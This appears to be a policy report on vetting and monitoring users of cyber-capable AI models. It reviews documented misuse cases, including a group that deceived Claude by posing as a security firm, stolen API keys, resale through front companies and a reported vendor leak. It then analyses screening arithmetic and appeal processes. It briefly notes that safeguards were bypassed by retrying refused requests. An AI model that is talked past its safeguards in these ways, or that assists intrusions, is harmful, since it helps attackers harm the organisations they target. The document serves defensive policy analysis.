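Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly published cases in which attackers used their models to break into computer systems. Nearly all of these attackers used general models through their own or stolen accounts, so they never went through a vetting programme. There appears to be no public record of a confirmed cyberattack by an approved user of either company's programme. We can still ask which of the five questions about an applicant would have stopped each attacker if the model had been gated, and whether monitoring did stop them.

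The table sorts the best-documented cases by how the attacker got access. Most come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Access | Case | Question most likely to have stopped it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | Extortionist who hit at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Is the applicant likely to misuse access? | Anthropic found it, after the 17 attacks |
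| Own account | State-backed group posing as security testers, 2025 | Who controls the applicant? Does it need access? | Anthropic found it, after a few break-ins |
| Own account | Group in China that included two students, about 50 targets | Is the applicant who (and where) it says it is? | Anthropic found it |
| Front company | AI developer MiniMax reselling access to American models | Who controls the applicant? | Anthropic traced the owner |
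| Stolen keys | Hacktivist who attacked European political groups for a month, 2026 | Can the applicant keep access from others? | Anthropic found it |
| Stolen key | Extortionists who used a victim's key for about three weeks | Can the applicant keep access from others? | Anthropic found it |
| AI company's supplier | Outsiders reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Can the supplier keep access from others? | Journalists reported it |
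| Downloaded model | No confirmed case; one group planned to use DeepSeek | None, because nobody approves the users | OpenAI saw the planning in ChatGPT |

### Attackers with accounts of their own

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. Monitoring ended the campaign, but by the time the company closed the accounts, the attacker had hit at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, according to the security firm Tenable (2025). Anthropic then built a classifier to detect this kind of activity.

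An identity check would have given Anthropic the extortionist's name, or at least forced the extortionist to use someone else's, but it would not have revealed the plan. Anthropic now requires evidence of testing work for Red Team Access. That requirement would have been a bigger obstacle, unless the extortionist also worked in security.

Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group persuaded Claude that the group was a security firm doing defensive testing, then attacked about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group breached a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

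The intruder at the hospital would tell the same lie. To get Red Team Access today, the group would have to tell it to a human reviewer as well, and support it with the documents required of a small testing firm. Many criminals would give up there. But a government could set up such a firm, or use a real one it already influences, and only a thorough check of who controls the firm would have much chance of exposing the government's role. Proof that each system's owner had consented to testing, which neither company requires, would have been a better test. None of the 30 or so targets had hired the group, and forging permission from all of them is much harder than forging one redacted contract.

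Anthropic's September report also weakens the case for relying on professional standing. One Chinese-speaking group attacked about 50 organisations, including several government agencies. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was being considered for an offensive security job at another. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so an honest answer about location would have excluded them. Otherwise, they looked like people starting an ordinary security career.

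Another attacker, linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, either company might have given the attacker a good reference.

Some attackers were easier to spot. OpenAI's case study *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose work matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. At least one used an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Screening new accounts against known malicious addresses, much as banks screen names, might have caught that account on the first day. A second case study with the same heading describes malware developers whom OpenAI linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it had seen them post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. Their requests to ChatGPT alone would not have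 revealed that information.

### What a gate would have left open

Even perfect vetting of who may use AI for exploit development would have denied these attackers only part of the help they used. Anthropic writes that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. AI instead lowered the cost of labour. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Much of that work resembles ordinary office work or programming, and no developer could restrict it to approved users without making a general model useless.

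Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the harm they can do. That may well be right, but attackers may also have got what they needed from older models with weaker safeguards. One case in the report suggests this. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills by training its own model on Fable's answers, a practice known as distillation. It gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. Restricting access to one company's model does less good if another company offers a nearly equivalent model without the same restrictions.

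### Front companies and resellers

The clearest example of hidden control involves MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, though it was not a cyberattack. MiniMax set up a shell company, with no obvious link to itself, that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic believes that MiniMax wanted to record customers' conversations and train its models on them.

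A check on the person who registered the shell company might have found nothing wrong. Asking for the beneficial owner would at least have forced MiniMax to tell the truth or put a false name on record, though launderers have given false names for years. Reselling also defeats questions about the users themselves, because the AI company has only one customer on record when thousands of unknown people may be using its models. Both companies' limits on approved users sharing access are therefore as important as the check on the applicant.

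Resale networks depend on large numbers of disposable accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one distillation campaign and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Requiring a passport and a live photograph for each account would have made this much more expensive. Anthropic can now require identity verification when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

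Passing an identity check does not prove who is using an account. One criminal in the September report had stockpiled exchange and marketplace accounts that had already passed identity verification, and had also stolen sessions from people who had just completed genuine checks.

### Stolen keys

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties, media and other organisations connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The hacktivist used only stolen API keys throughout the month-long campaign. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain.

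The owners of these keys were legitimate customers, and closer checks of their passports or company records would only have confirmed that. The misuse depended on whether they could keep others from using their access. Anthropic's seven-day limit on approved organisations' keys would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the thief could get back into the owner's systems and take the new key too. OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber would probably have stopped the thief altogether.

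Account owners sometimes first learn of unauthorised use from the bill. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who found a $25,000 charge for use he had never authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security, but the amounts suggest that owners can be slow to notice.

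Monitoring can more easily detect misuse of a stolen API key if the key's owner does no security work. A retailer, for example, has no reason to ask a model for help with an attack, so such a request would stand out. Misuse is much harder to detect if the key belongs to a penetration testing firm, because the thief's requests would look like the work the firm was approved to do. That makes an approved firm's key more useful to a thief than an ordinary customer's.

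A Russian-speaking criminal or criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model. The attacker never reached the model but stole other companies' keys from an AI vendor. Anthropic says other groups have tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

### The reported leak of Mythos Preview

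One group of outsiders may have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. They had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one member reportedly worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access.

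All three accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

If the report is right, better vetting of Project Glasswing's partners would have made no difference, because the weak point was a supplier to Anthropic. The group kept its access for two weeks and reportedly carried out no attacks, so monitoring for attacks would have found little. Checking the model's users against a list of authorized users might have exposed the group immediately.

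### Professionals whom most vetting would have passed

Two American prosecutions concern people whose jobs would have made them strong applicants. AI played no part in the charges in either.

In 2023 three Americans who worked in cybersecurity attacked companies in the United States with BlackCat ransomware. Its makers let others use it in exchange for 20% of any ransom. One of the men, Ryan Goldberg, managed responses to break-ins at the security firm Sygnia, and another, Kevin Martin, negotiated with ransomware gangs on victims' behalf at DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. The men extorted about $1.2 million from one victim, and their attack on a doctor's office led to a leak of patient data. A judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each in spring 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware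 Sentenced*.

The third man, Angelo Martino, was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July. He was also a negotiator, and had sold BlackCat's operators the confidential bargaining positions of his employer's clients. According to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, Martin joined Martino's company after the conspiracy had begun. A background check on a new employee cannot find a crime that nobody has yet discovered.

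All three had real names, real employers and an obvious need for defensive tools. As employees of security firms, they could have gained access through their employer's approval or applied for Defense Access as individuals. Monitoring would have had a better chance of stopping them than vetting, because a request for help with BlackCat would have broken Anthropic's ban on ransomware work, which also applies to approved users.

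Peter Williams is a harder case because monitoring would probably have missed him too. He ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and previously unknown software flaws, according to The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*. Over three years he stole eight exploit components that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

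Suppose an approved red team had used a model to write the same exploits, and its manager had then copied and sold them. The AI company would have seen only genuine, authorised requests, because the crime began after the team had finished using the model. Only the employer could have noticed the copying, and detecting the payments would have required someone to monitor the manager's finances.

Williams bought watches, jewellery and property. Clearance officials look for this kind of spending, but a senior executive can explain a lot of expensive purchases. When the Department of Justice announced his sentence, it did not say whether he held a clearance. A nationality rule like the order of June 2026 would have excluded Williams, who is Australian, but admitted Goldberg, Martin and Martino.

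### Workers hired under false names

American prosecutors have also brought cases over North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at US companies under false or stolen identities. These employers are real companies that could pass any check on their registration or ownership. If one of them hires such a worker into its security team, the worker gets the team's access. The employer may even have run the background check that Anthropic requires for the two higher tiers, and received the clean record of the person whose name the worker was using.

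OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts connected with several suspected deceptive hiring schemes. There appears to be no public case of a worker hired this way reaching a restricted model, but it could happen because the organisation chooses most of the users. Checking each person live would make the scheme harder, and it need not cost much in Red Team Access, which allows at most 75 users per organisation. It would not stop a worker if an accomplice took the check in their place.

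### How much monitoring catches

Monitoring finds some misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its cyber rules. OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, though that count also includes scams and propaganda.

Neither number can be compared with a known total. Monitoring works very well if the 832 accounts were nearly all the attackers on the platform, but it missed most of them if there were 8,000. Other cases show that it does miss some. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after outside researchers tipped it off. In a fraud that used AI personas on dating apps, no single exchange revealed the deception, and the model stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled.

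A company could better estimate how much misuse it catches by paying testers to simulate misuse from both ordinary and approved accounts, without warning its monitoring staff. The share of testers caught and the number of days it took to catch them would be more informative than another count of bans.

### Why the published cases are a biased sample

Published cases are not a reliable guide to the mix of attackers who misuse AI. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, so careless attackers are probably over-represented. Someone who reuses an email address or boasts on Telegram is much more likely to appear in a threat report than someone who does neither. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

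Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said its staff get "just a glimpse" of how an attacker uses any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had reported one of the actors OpenAI disrupted, so adding the two companies' cases counts at least one attacker twice.

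The gap is widest for models that anyone can download. Axios reports that a group using a cluster of Chinese-language accounts refined phishing tools with ChatGPT and wanted to run them on DeepSeek, whose models are freely downloadable. OpenAI learned of the plan because part of the work took place on its service. It is unclear whether the group carried out the plan, or whether it meant to download a DeepSeek model or use the hosted version. An attacker who did everything on a downloaded model would have no account to ban, and would appear in a report only if a victim or the police worked out which model the attacker had used.

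The absence of published attacks by approved users is weak evidence for a different reason, which is that the approval tiers are new. Anthropic's September report covers activity up to August 2026, the month OpenAI launched its Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic did not open its own three tiers until October.

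## The arithmetic of screening for rare misuse

Nobody knows how many applicants for gated access would misuse it, but we can calculate how a check would perform under different assumptions. If misusers are rare, most of the people a developer refuses will be honest, even if its check is good. Refusing them can still be the right policy, depending on how much harm it prevents and whether a refused attacker can download a model that is nearly as capable.

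### Why most refused applicants would be honest

How well a check performs depends on the share of applicants who are misusers (the base rate), the share of misusers it flags (the detection rate), and the share of honest applicants it flags (the false-positive rate).

In an invented case, 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them would misuse it, a base rate of 0.1%. The check flags 80% of the misusers and 5% of the honest applicants, and the developer refuses everyone it flags.

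| | Misusers | Honest applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Admitted | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who are misusers, is 80 out of 5,075, or about 1.6%. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

predictive value = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

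When honest applicants outnumber misusers by 999 to one, a check that catches 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants will flag far more honest applicants than misusers. A flagged applicant therefore has only a 1.6% chance of being a misuser. A manager could easily confuse this figure with the 80% detection rate and assume that a flagged applicant is probably a misuser.

The predictive value depends most on the base rate. It would be 14% for the same check if one applicant in 100 were a misuser, but 0.16% if one in 10,000 were. Flagging all 100 misusers would raise the predictive value to only 2%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 7%.

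The same check still does a lot of good, even though it turns away one honest applicant in 20. It keeps out four-fifths of the misusers, cutting their share of the people admitted from 0.1% to about 0.02%.

### A second review

Suppose a human reviewer then checks the 5,075 flagged applicants and refuses 90% of the misusers and 10% of the honest ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first check's, the developer refuses 72 misusers and about 500 honest applicants, and the predictive value rises to almost 13%. Compared with refusing everyone flagged, the review lets in about 4,500 more honest applicants and eight more misusers.

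Mistakes in the two reviews are rarely independent, though, because both tend to rely on the same evidence. Suppose the first check flagged 2,000 of the honest applicants because they have no employer or public record of security work. A reviewer who sees the same gaps will probably distrust them too. If the reviewer refuses 90% of those 2,000 and 10% of the other flagged honest applicants, the developer refuses about 2,100 honest people instead of 500, and the predictive value drops to about 3%.

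The first check and the reviewer also tend to make the same mistakes about misusers. A front company with documents good enough to pass the first check never reaches the reviewer, and would probably satisfy the reviewer if it did.

A second reviewer who knows the first result is even less independent. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector tests, notes that examiners who see earlier verdicts will agree with one another more often but probably reach less accurate decisions. A developer could mix some unflagged files in with the flagged ones and not tell the reviewer which are which. The reviewer could also use different evidence, for instance by telephoning a client instead of rereading the contract. Both steps would make the reviews more independent, and checking unflagged files might also catch a few of the 20 misusers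 whom the first check missed.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's review is also the classic use of this arithmetic in security clearances. The council considered whether the Energy Department should screen its laboratory staff with lie-detector tests. It imagined 10,000 employees of whom ten were spies, the same base rate as in the invented case, and assumed a better test than the evidence supported. If one spy and one loyal employee took this test, the spy would get the more suspicious result 90% of the time.

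An examiner still has to choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. In the National Research Council's figures, a cut-off that catches eight of the ten spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, so a person who fails has a 0.5% chance of being a spy. A more lenient cut-off fails only 39 loyal employees but lets eight spies pass. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% achieved by passing everybody without a test.

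The same test does much better with criminal suspects. If half of the suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off. An AI company could therefore save its most intrusive checks for accounts that its monitoring has already flagged, since misusers should be much more common among them than among new applicants.

The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that if they used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. It was just as worried about the people who passed, because officials in several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared a person of suspicion. With a lenient cut-off, an agency learns very little from a pass beyond what it already knew, which is that hardly anyone is a spy. Congress directed the Energy Department to revamp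 its testing programme with the review in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

The figures are a weaker argument against using lie-detector tests as a deterrent or a way to get confessions, because those uses depend on what employees believe about the test. The council thought the tests probably do both, but found little research on deterrence.

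### When refusal is worth its cost

In the invented case, a single check leads the developer to refuse about 62 honest applicants for every misuser. Whether that is too many depends on how the harm from refusing an honest applicant compares with the harm from approving a misuser.

Let B be the value lost when a developer refuses an honest user, including the flaws that user would have fixed. Let H be the harm that refusing a misuser averts. If an applicant has a chance q of misusing access, approving the applicant costs q × H on average, and refusing costs (1 − q) × B. Refusal is the better choice when the first is larger, which happens when:

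q > B ÷ (B + H)

For the people flagged in the invented case, q is 1.6%, so refusal is justified only if H is more than about 62 times B. For example, if losing access costs an honest user $2,000, refusing a misuser has to prevent at least $125,000 of harm.

A single attack can do far more damage than that. The security professionals who used BlackCat ransomware extorted about $1.2 million from one victim. But they did so without any known help from AI, and H includes only the harm that refusal would avert. If refusing a model to a similar group reduced the amount it extorted by a tenth, H would be $120,000, just below the threshold.

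A developer can also respond to a flag by asking for more evidence. At $2,000 each, refusing 4,995 honest applicants costs about $10 million. Asking them all for another document might cost them $50 each, or $250,000 in total. If a second, independent review then refused only 500 of them, the total cost would be about $1.25 million. The developer would admit eight more misusers than if it refused everyone flagged, so the review is worthwhile unless refusing those eight would prevent more than about $1.1 million of harm each.

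National Research Council members declined to do this kind of calculation for lie-detector tests. They saw no scientific basis for measuring low morale at a laboratory and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on the same numerical scale. The same objection applies here, since B falls largely on applicants and H on strangers whose systems some of them attack, and people can reasonably disagree about how to compare the two. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how large H must be for a given policy to make sense. A developer that refuses people on weak evidence should be willing to say that it believes H is that large.

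### What a refused attacker can download

H is smaller if the attacker has a good substitute. Suppose an attacker would do $500,000 of damage with a restricted model and $400,000 with one that anyone can download. Refusal then averts only $100,000, which is below the $125,000 threshold.

But honest users can download the same model, so B shrinks too. If a refused defender can do half the work with the substitute, B falls from $2,000 to $1,000, the threshold falls to about $62,000, and refusal is justified again. Substitutes therefore weaken the case for refusal only if they help attackers more than defenders. They may well, because a hospital engineer, unlike an intruder, may need permission to run a foreign company's model on the hospital's computers.

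Monitoring reduces H further. An attacker whom monitoring would have stopped within a day might do more damage with a weaker downloadable ("open-weight") model that nobody monitors. H is then negative, meaning that refusing the attacker increases the harm. This is a reason to improve monitoring before tightening vetting, at least where the downloadable models are nearly as good.

The cyber capabilities of open-weight models change quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in mid-2026 for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply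 asked again.

The latest estimate for cyber skills, from October, puts the best downloadable model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This doesn't show that the gap has widened since the summer, because Lee and Barry's research group, Epoch AI, combines different tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's index. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April, scores 165, and the leading models in October scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

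Downloadable models may be less far behind in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public models, and that the best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The AI companies' unreleased models could be further ahead.

Kimi's lag in cyber skills is probably longer than 93 days, because its developer, Moonshot, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the published version solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, while a version trained on the full data solved 90.5%. The previous Kimi model had solved only 33.3%, so removing the material took away only a small part of the gain. The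 lag depends partly on such choices by a handful of companies, and another developer may choose differently.

Even a lag of a few months can make a large difference to what attackers can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards turned off, the two models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in the summer, never did. An attacker limited to models no better than GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail against such a network, so refusing that attacker one of the newest models would prevent real harm.

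Refusing an applicant averts much less harm when the job is easier. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, anyone can do the same without applying to Anthropic or OpenAI.

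### A different cut-off for each tier

In the invented case, the two independent reviews sort applicants into three groups. Refusing a group is worthwhile only if H divided by B is greater than the number of honest applicants per misuser in that group.

| Result | Misusers | Honest applicants | Refuse the group if H is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both reviews | 72 | 500 | 7 times B |
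| Flagged, then cleared | 8 | 4,495 | 562 times B |
| Never flagged | 20 | 94,905 | 4,745 times B |

If H is 20 times B, the developer should refuse only the people who fail both reviews. If H is 1,000 times B, it should refuse everyone the first check flags, and the second review is unnecessary. If H is more than 4,745 times B, it should not admit strangers. This is close to Anthropic's policy in April, when the company itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. The clearance rule that officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security also makes sense only if H is enormous compared with B.

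The ratio differs between tiers because the tiers unlock different capabilities. In OpenAI's August test, the lower Blue tier gave almost no extra help with advanced attacks, so H was close to zero for those attacks and even an applicant with a fairly suspicious file was probably worth admitting. H could be very large for the Red tier, whose specialised model refused very little.

B, the loss from refusing a legitimate user, also rises in the higher tier. A penetration testing firm that cannot use the best tools may lose clients, while a hobbyist loses a convenience. The National Research Council similarly noted that wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist is a greater loss than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener. A stricter cut-off for the higher tier is therefore right only if H, the harm from approving an attacker, rises faster than B. It probably does, because a testing firm's loss is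 limited by the value of its work, while an attack on a power grid could harm millions of people.

The cut-off should also change over time. Six months after a model's release, a downloadable model may be able to do most of the same jobs, and many refusals that once prevented serious harm will then prevent little. A developer that keeps the same criteria as its model ages is probably refusing too many people.

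### Replacing the invented numbers

A developer could measure the false-positive rate fairly easily. It could recruit 400 security professionals it already has good reason to trust and have them apply under their own names, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers refused 20 of them, the rate would be about 5%. To estimate the detection rate, it could hire testers to apply with front companies and borrowed identities, much as the researchers did when they posed as buyers of shell companies. The estimate would probably be too high, since real attackers may think of tricks that the testers don't.

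The base rate is harder to estimate because refused applicants never get the chance to misuse the model. One solution is to admit a random sample of flagged applicants to the lowest tier and watch them closely. If the invented figures were right, a sample of 500 would include about eight misusers. Finding eight would be consistent with a predictive value anywhere from about 0.7% to 3%, but it would still be enough to disprove a claim that half of the people the developer refuses are criminals. The experiment would let in a few attackers the developer would otherwise have refused, so it is defensible only where H is small and staff read alerts promptly.

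A developer has to monitor many users without finding misuse before it can conclude that misuse is rare. If it monitors 3,000 approved users and finds no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level, even if monitoring catches every case. If monitoring catches only half of all misuse, the developer needs 6,000 users to rule out the same rate. It therefore has to test how much misuse its monitoring catches before it can estimate how rare misuse is.

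To make any of these estimates, a programme would have to record:

- the result of each check separately, before anyone makes the final decision
- the reason for each flag and each refusal
- the tier, the model and the version of the rules in force at the time
- how long it followed each approved user, and any misuse it confirmed
- which refused applicants it later approved on better evidence.

Estimating B and H requires information from outside the programme. The developer could ask refused applicants what they used instead and what work they gave up. After an attack, investigators could record which steps a downloadable model could have done and which needed a restricted one. Misuse by approved users is probably rare enough that one company would wait years for a useful number of cases. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore learn more by agreeing on common definitions and combining their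 counts.

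## Refusal, reasons and appeal

If misuse is rare, most people an AI company refuses will be honest, so it matters what they can do next. An American contractor about to lose a clearance gets written allegations, a hearing and an appeal. A bank customer can sometimes get a reason and complain to an ombudsman. Someone refused by Anthropic or OpenAI can usually do little more than try again.

| | Contractor refused a clearance | Bank customer refused or dropped | Applicant to an AI programme |
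|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written, before the final decision | 90 days for new British accounts; in the US, whatever the contract says | Email with the decision; access can end at any time |
| Reasons | A list of specific allegations | Required for EU basic accounts and new British ones, with exceptions for suspected crime | None promised for most refusals |
| Evidence | The government's file, except some secret material | Personal data on request in the EU and Britain, with exceptions | Same data rights |
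| Hearing | Yes, on request | No | No |
| Independent decision-maker | A judge from outside the investigating agency | An ombudsman or similar body in Britain and the EU | None |
| Deadline | 20 days for the applicant's reply; no fixed limit on the whole case | 10 business days to decide on an EU basic account | Anthropic has targets for most first decisions, but none for reviewing a refusal |
| Court | Rarely examines the merits | Contract, discrimination and data-protection claims | Similar claims, largely untested |

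### A contractor's reply and hearing

The 31-year-old security researcher with an old break-in, medical debts and a father abroad would probably get her clearance. If the government leaned towards refusing, it would first send her a Statement of Reasons, which lists each allegation separately. *DOHA Hearings*, Jones's guide for cleared workers, explains what happens next.

She has 20 days to reply under oath, admitting or denying each allegation. If she wants a hearing, she must ask for it in that reply. If her answer shows that an allegation is unfounded, the government's lawyer can withdraw the statement, and the case may end there. If neither side asks for a hearing, she receives the government's file and has 30 days to respond, and a judge then decides from the written record.

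An administrative judge from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) usually holds the hearing by video call. The judge is a lawyer who works for the same department, but not for the agency that investigated the applicant. The applicant can bring a lawyer at her own expense, or a relative, and both sides can question witnesses. The judge cannot order anyone to attend, so a former manager who would speak well of the applicant may decline.

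The government has to support its allegations with "substantial evidence", which can be less than is needed to show that they are probably true. The applicant then has to explain or mitigate them. If the allegation is about unpaid debt, bank records showing a year of repayments would help her much more than a promise to pay.

The losing side has 15 days to give notice of an appeal and 45 days to submit its argument, both counted from the date of the judge's decision. The three members of the Appeal Board look for errors by the judge and accept no new evidence. If the applicant loses, she must wait a year from the judge's decision before she can reapply, and an employer must sponsor her again. The government will not pay her lawyer even if she wins.

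### Few reversals and long waits

DOHA publishes neither a reversal rate nor an average waiting time. The best figures on reversals are old and come from a lawyer, Sheldon Cohen, who examined all 898 Appeal Board decisions from January 2000 to May 2006, according to ClearanceJobs' *Majority of DOHA Appeals Still Result in Clearance Denial* (2021). The board reversed 6 of the 745 refusals that applicants appealed (0.8%) and 82 of the 153 approvals that the government appealed (54%). It sent another 23 refusals and 42 approvals back to the judge, who usually rewrote the decision without changing the result.

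FAS's *Foreign Influence and Security Clearance Determinations* quotes Cohen's view that the government was "virtually assured" of winning its appeals. Part of the government's advantage over applicants is that its lawyers can pick the strongest of many cases to appeal, while an applicant has only one. The rule that any doubt counts against the applicant probably also makes an approval easier to overturn than a refusal.

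An applicant's best chance therefore comes before the appeal. Applicants who have a hearing do about 33% better than those whose cases a judge decides on paper, according to ClearanceJobs' *New DCSA Due Process and Appeals Procedure* (2025). Some of that difference may be because people with good explanations are more willing to face questions.

Applicants in recent cases waited months for a decision. Jones describes a software engineer who waited 266 days from the Statement of Reasons to the judge's refusal, including 43 days when a government shutdown kept the judges from working. In the DOHA Appeal Board's *Appeal Board Decision* (2025), the judge took 258 days and the appeal took another two months. Another applicant, in *ISCR Case No. 25-00062* (2026), waited 14 months for the board's decision. An AI company could not copy this timetable, because after 14 months a downloadable model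 would probably be as good as the one the applicant had asked to use.

### When the investigator held the hearing

Military personnel and civilian employees of the department have weaker rights than contractors. They can appear before a DOHA judge when they appeal, but the judge only recommends a result, according to DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*. An appeals board in their own part of the department decides the appeal.

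In December 2024, DCSA, the main agency for background investigations, began offering these employees a hearing, led by one of its own senior adjudicators, before it decided their cases. The top lawyer at the Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, ended the programme in February 2026. The lawyer's memorandum, *Legal Determination* (2026), said that the rules entitle employees to appear before someone other than the investigating entity, which was DCSA. It added that DCSA had not respected employees' rights to a lawyer and to witnesses, and had not shown them the evidence in time.

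It voided every decision from those hearings and sent the cases to DOHA. Employees who lost may get a remedy if DOHA finds the process was unfair. Those who won may face a new hearing if their approval probably harmed national security. In May, a Justice Department opinion applied the same reasoning to military intelligence agencies that investigate their own staff, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026). The opinion argued that applicants should have someone who can take a fresh look at the evidence.

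### What courts will review

Contractors owe much of their protection to William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who ran a company that made military equipment. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to secrets because of alleged Communist sympathies. He lost his job and could not find another in his field. Greene said the friends who had raised suspicion were his former wife's. He never saw the confidential reports about him, and the board that first heard his case had apparently never met the informants behind them.

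In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled in Greene's favour because neither the president nor Congress had authorised the Defense Department to take away people's jobs without letting them question their accusers. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a system. But it stated the principle that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose the evidence and give that person a chance to show "that it is untrue".

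A later executive order gave most contractors the right to cross-examine witnesses, according to ClearanceJobs. Exceptions remain for secret evidence. If a case depends partly on evidence that the contractor could not challenge, only the Secretary of Defense can issue the final refusal, after personally reviewing the record.

The Court was much less helpful to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of criminal convictions and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal could not review the merits of the refusal. It could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the required procedure. The Court wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance, and that outsiders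 without expertise could not judge how much risk an agency should accept.

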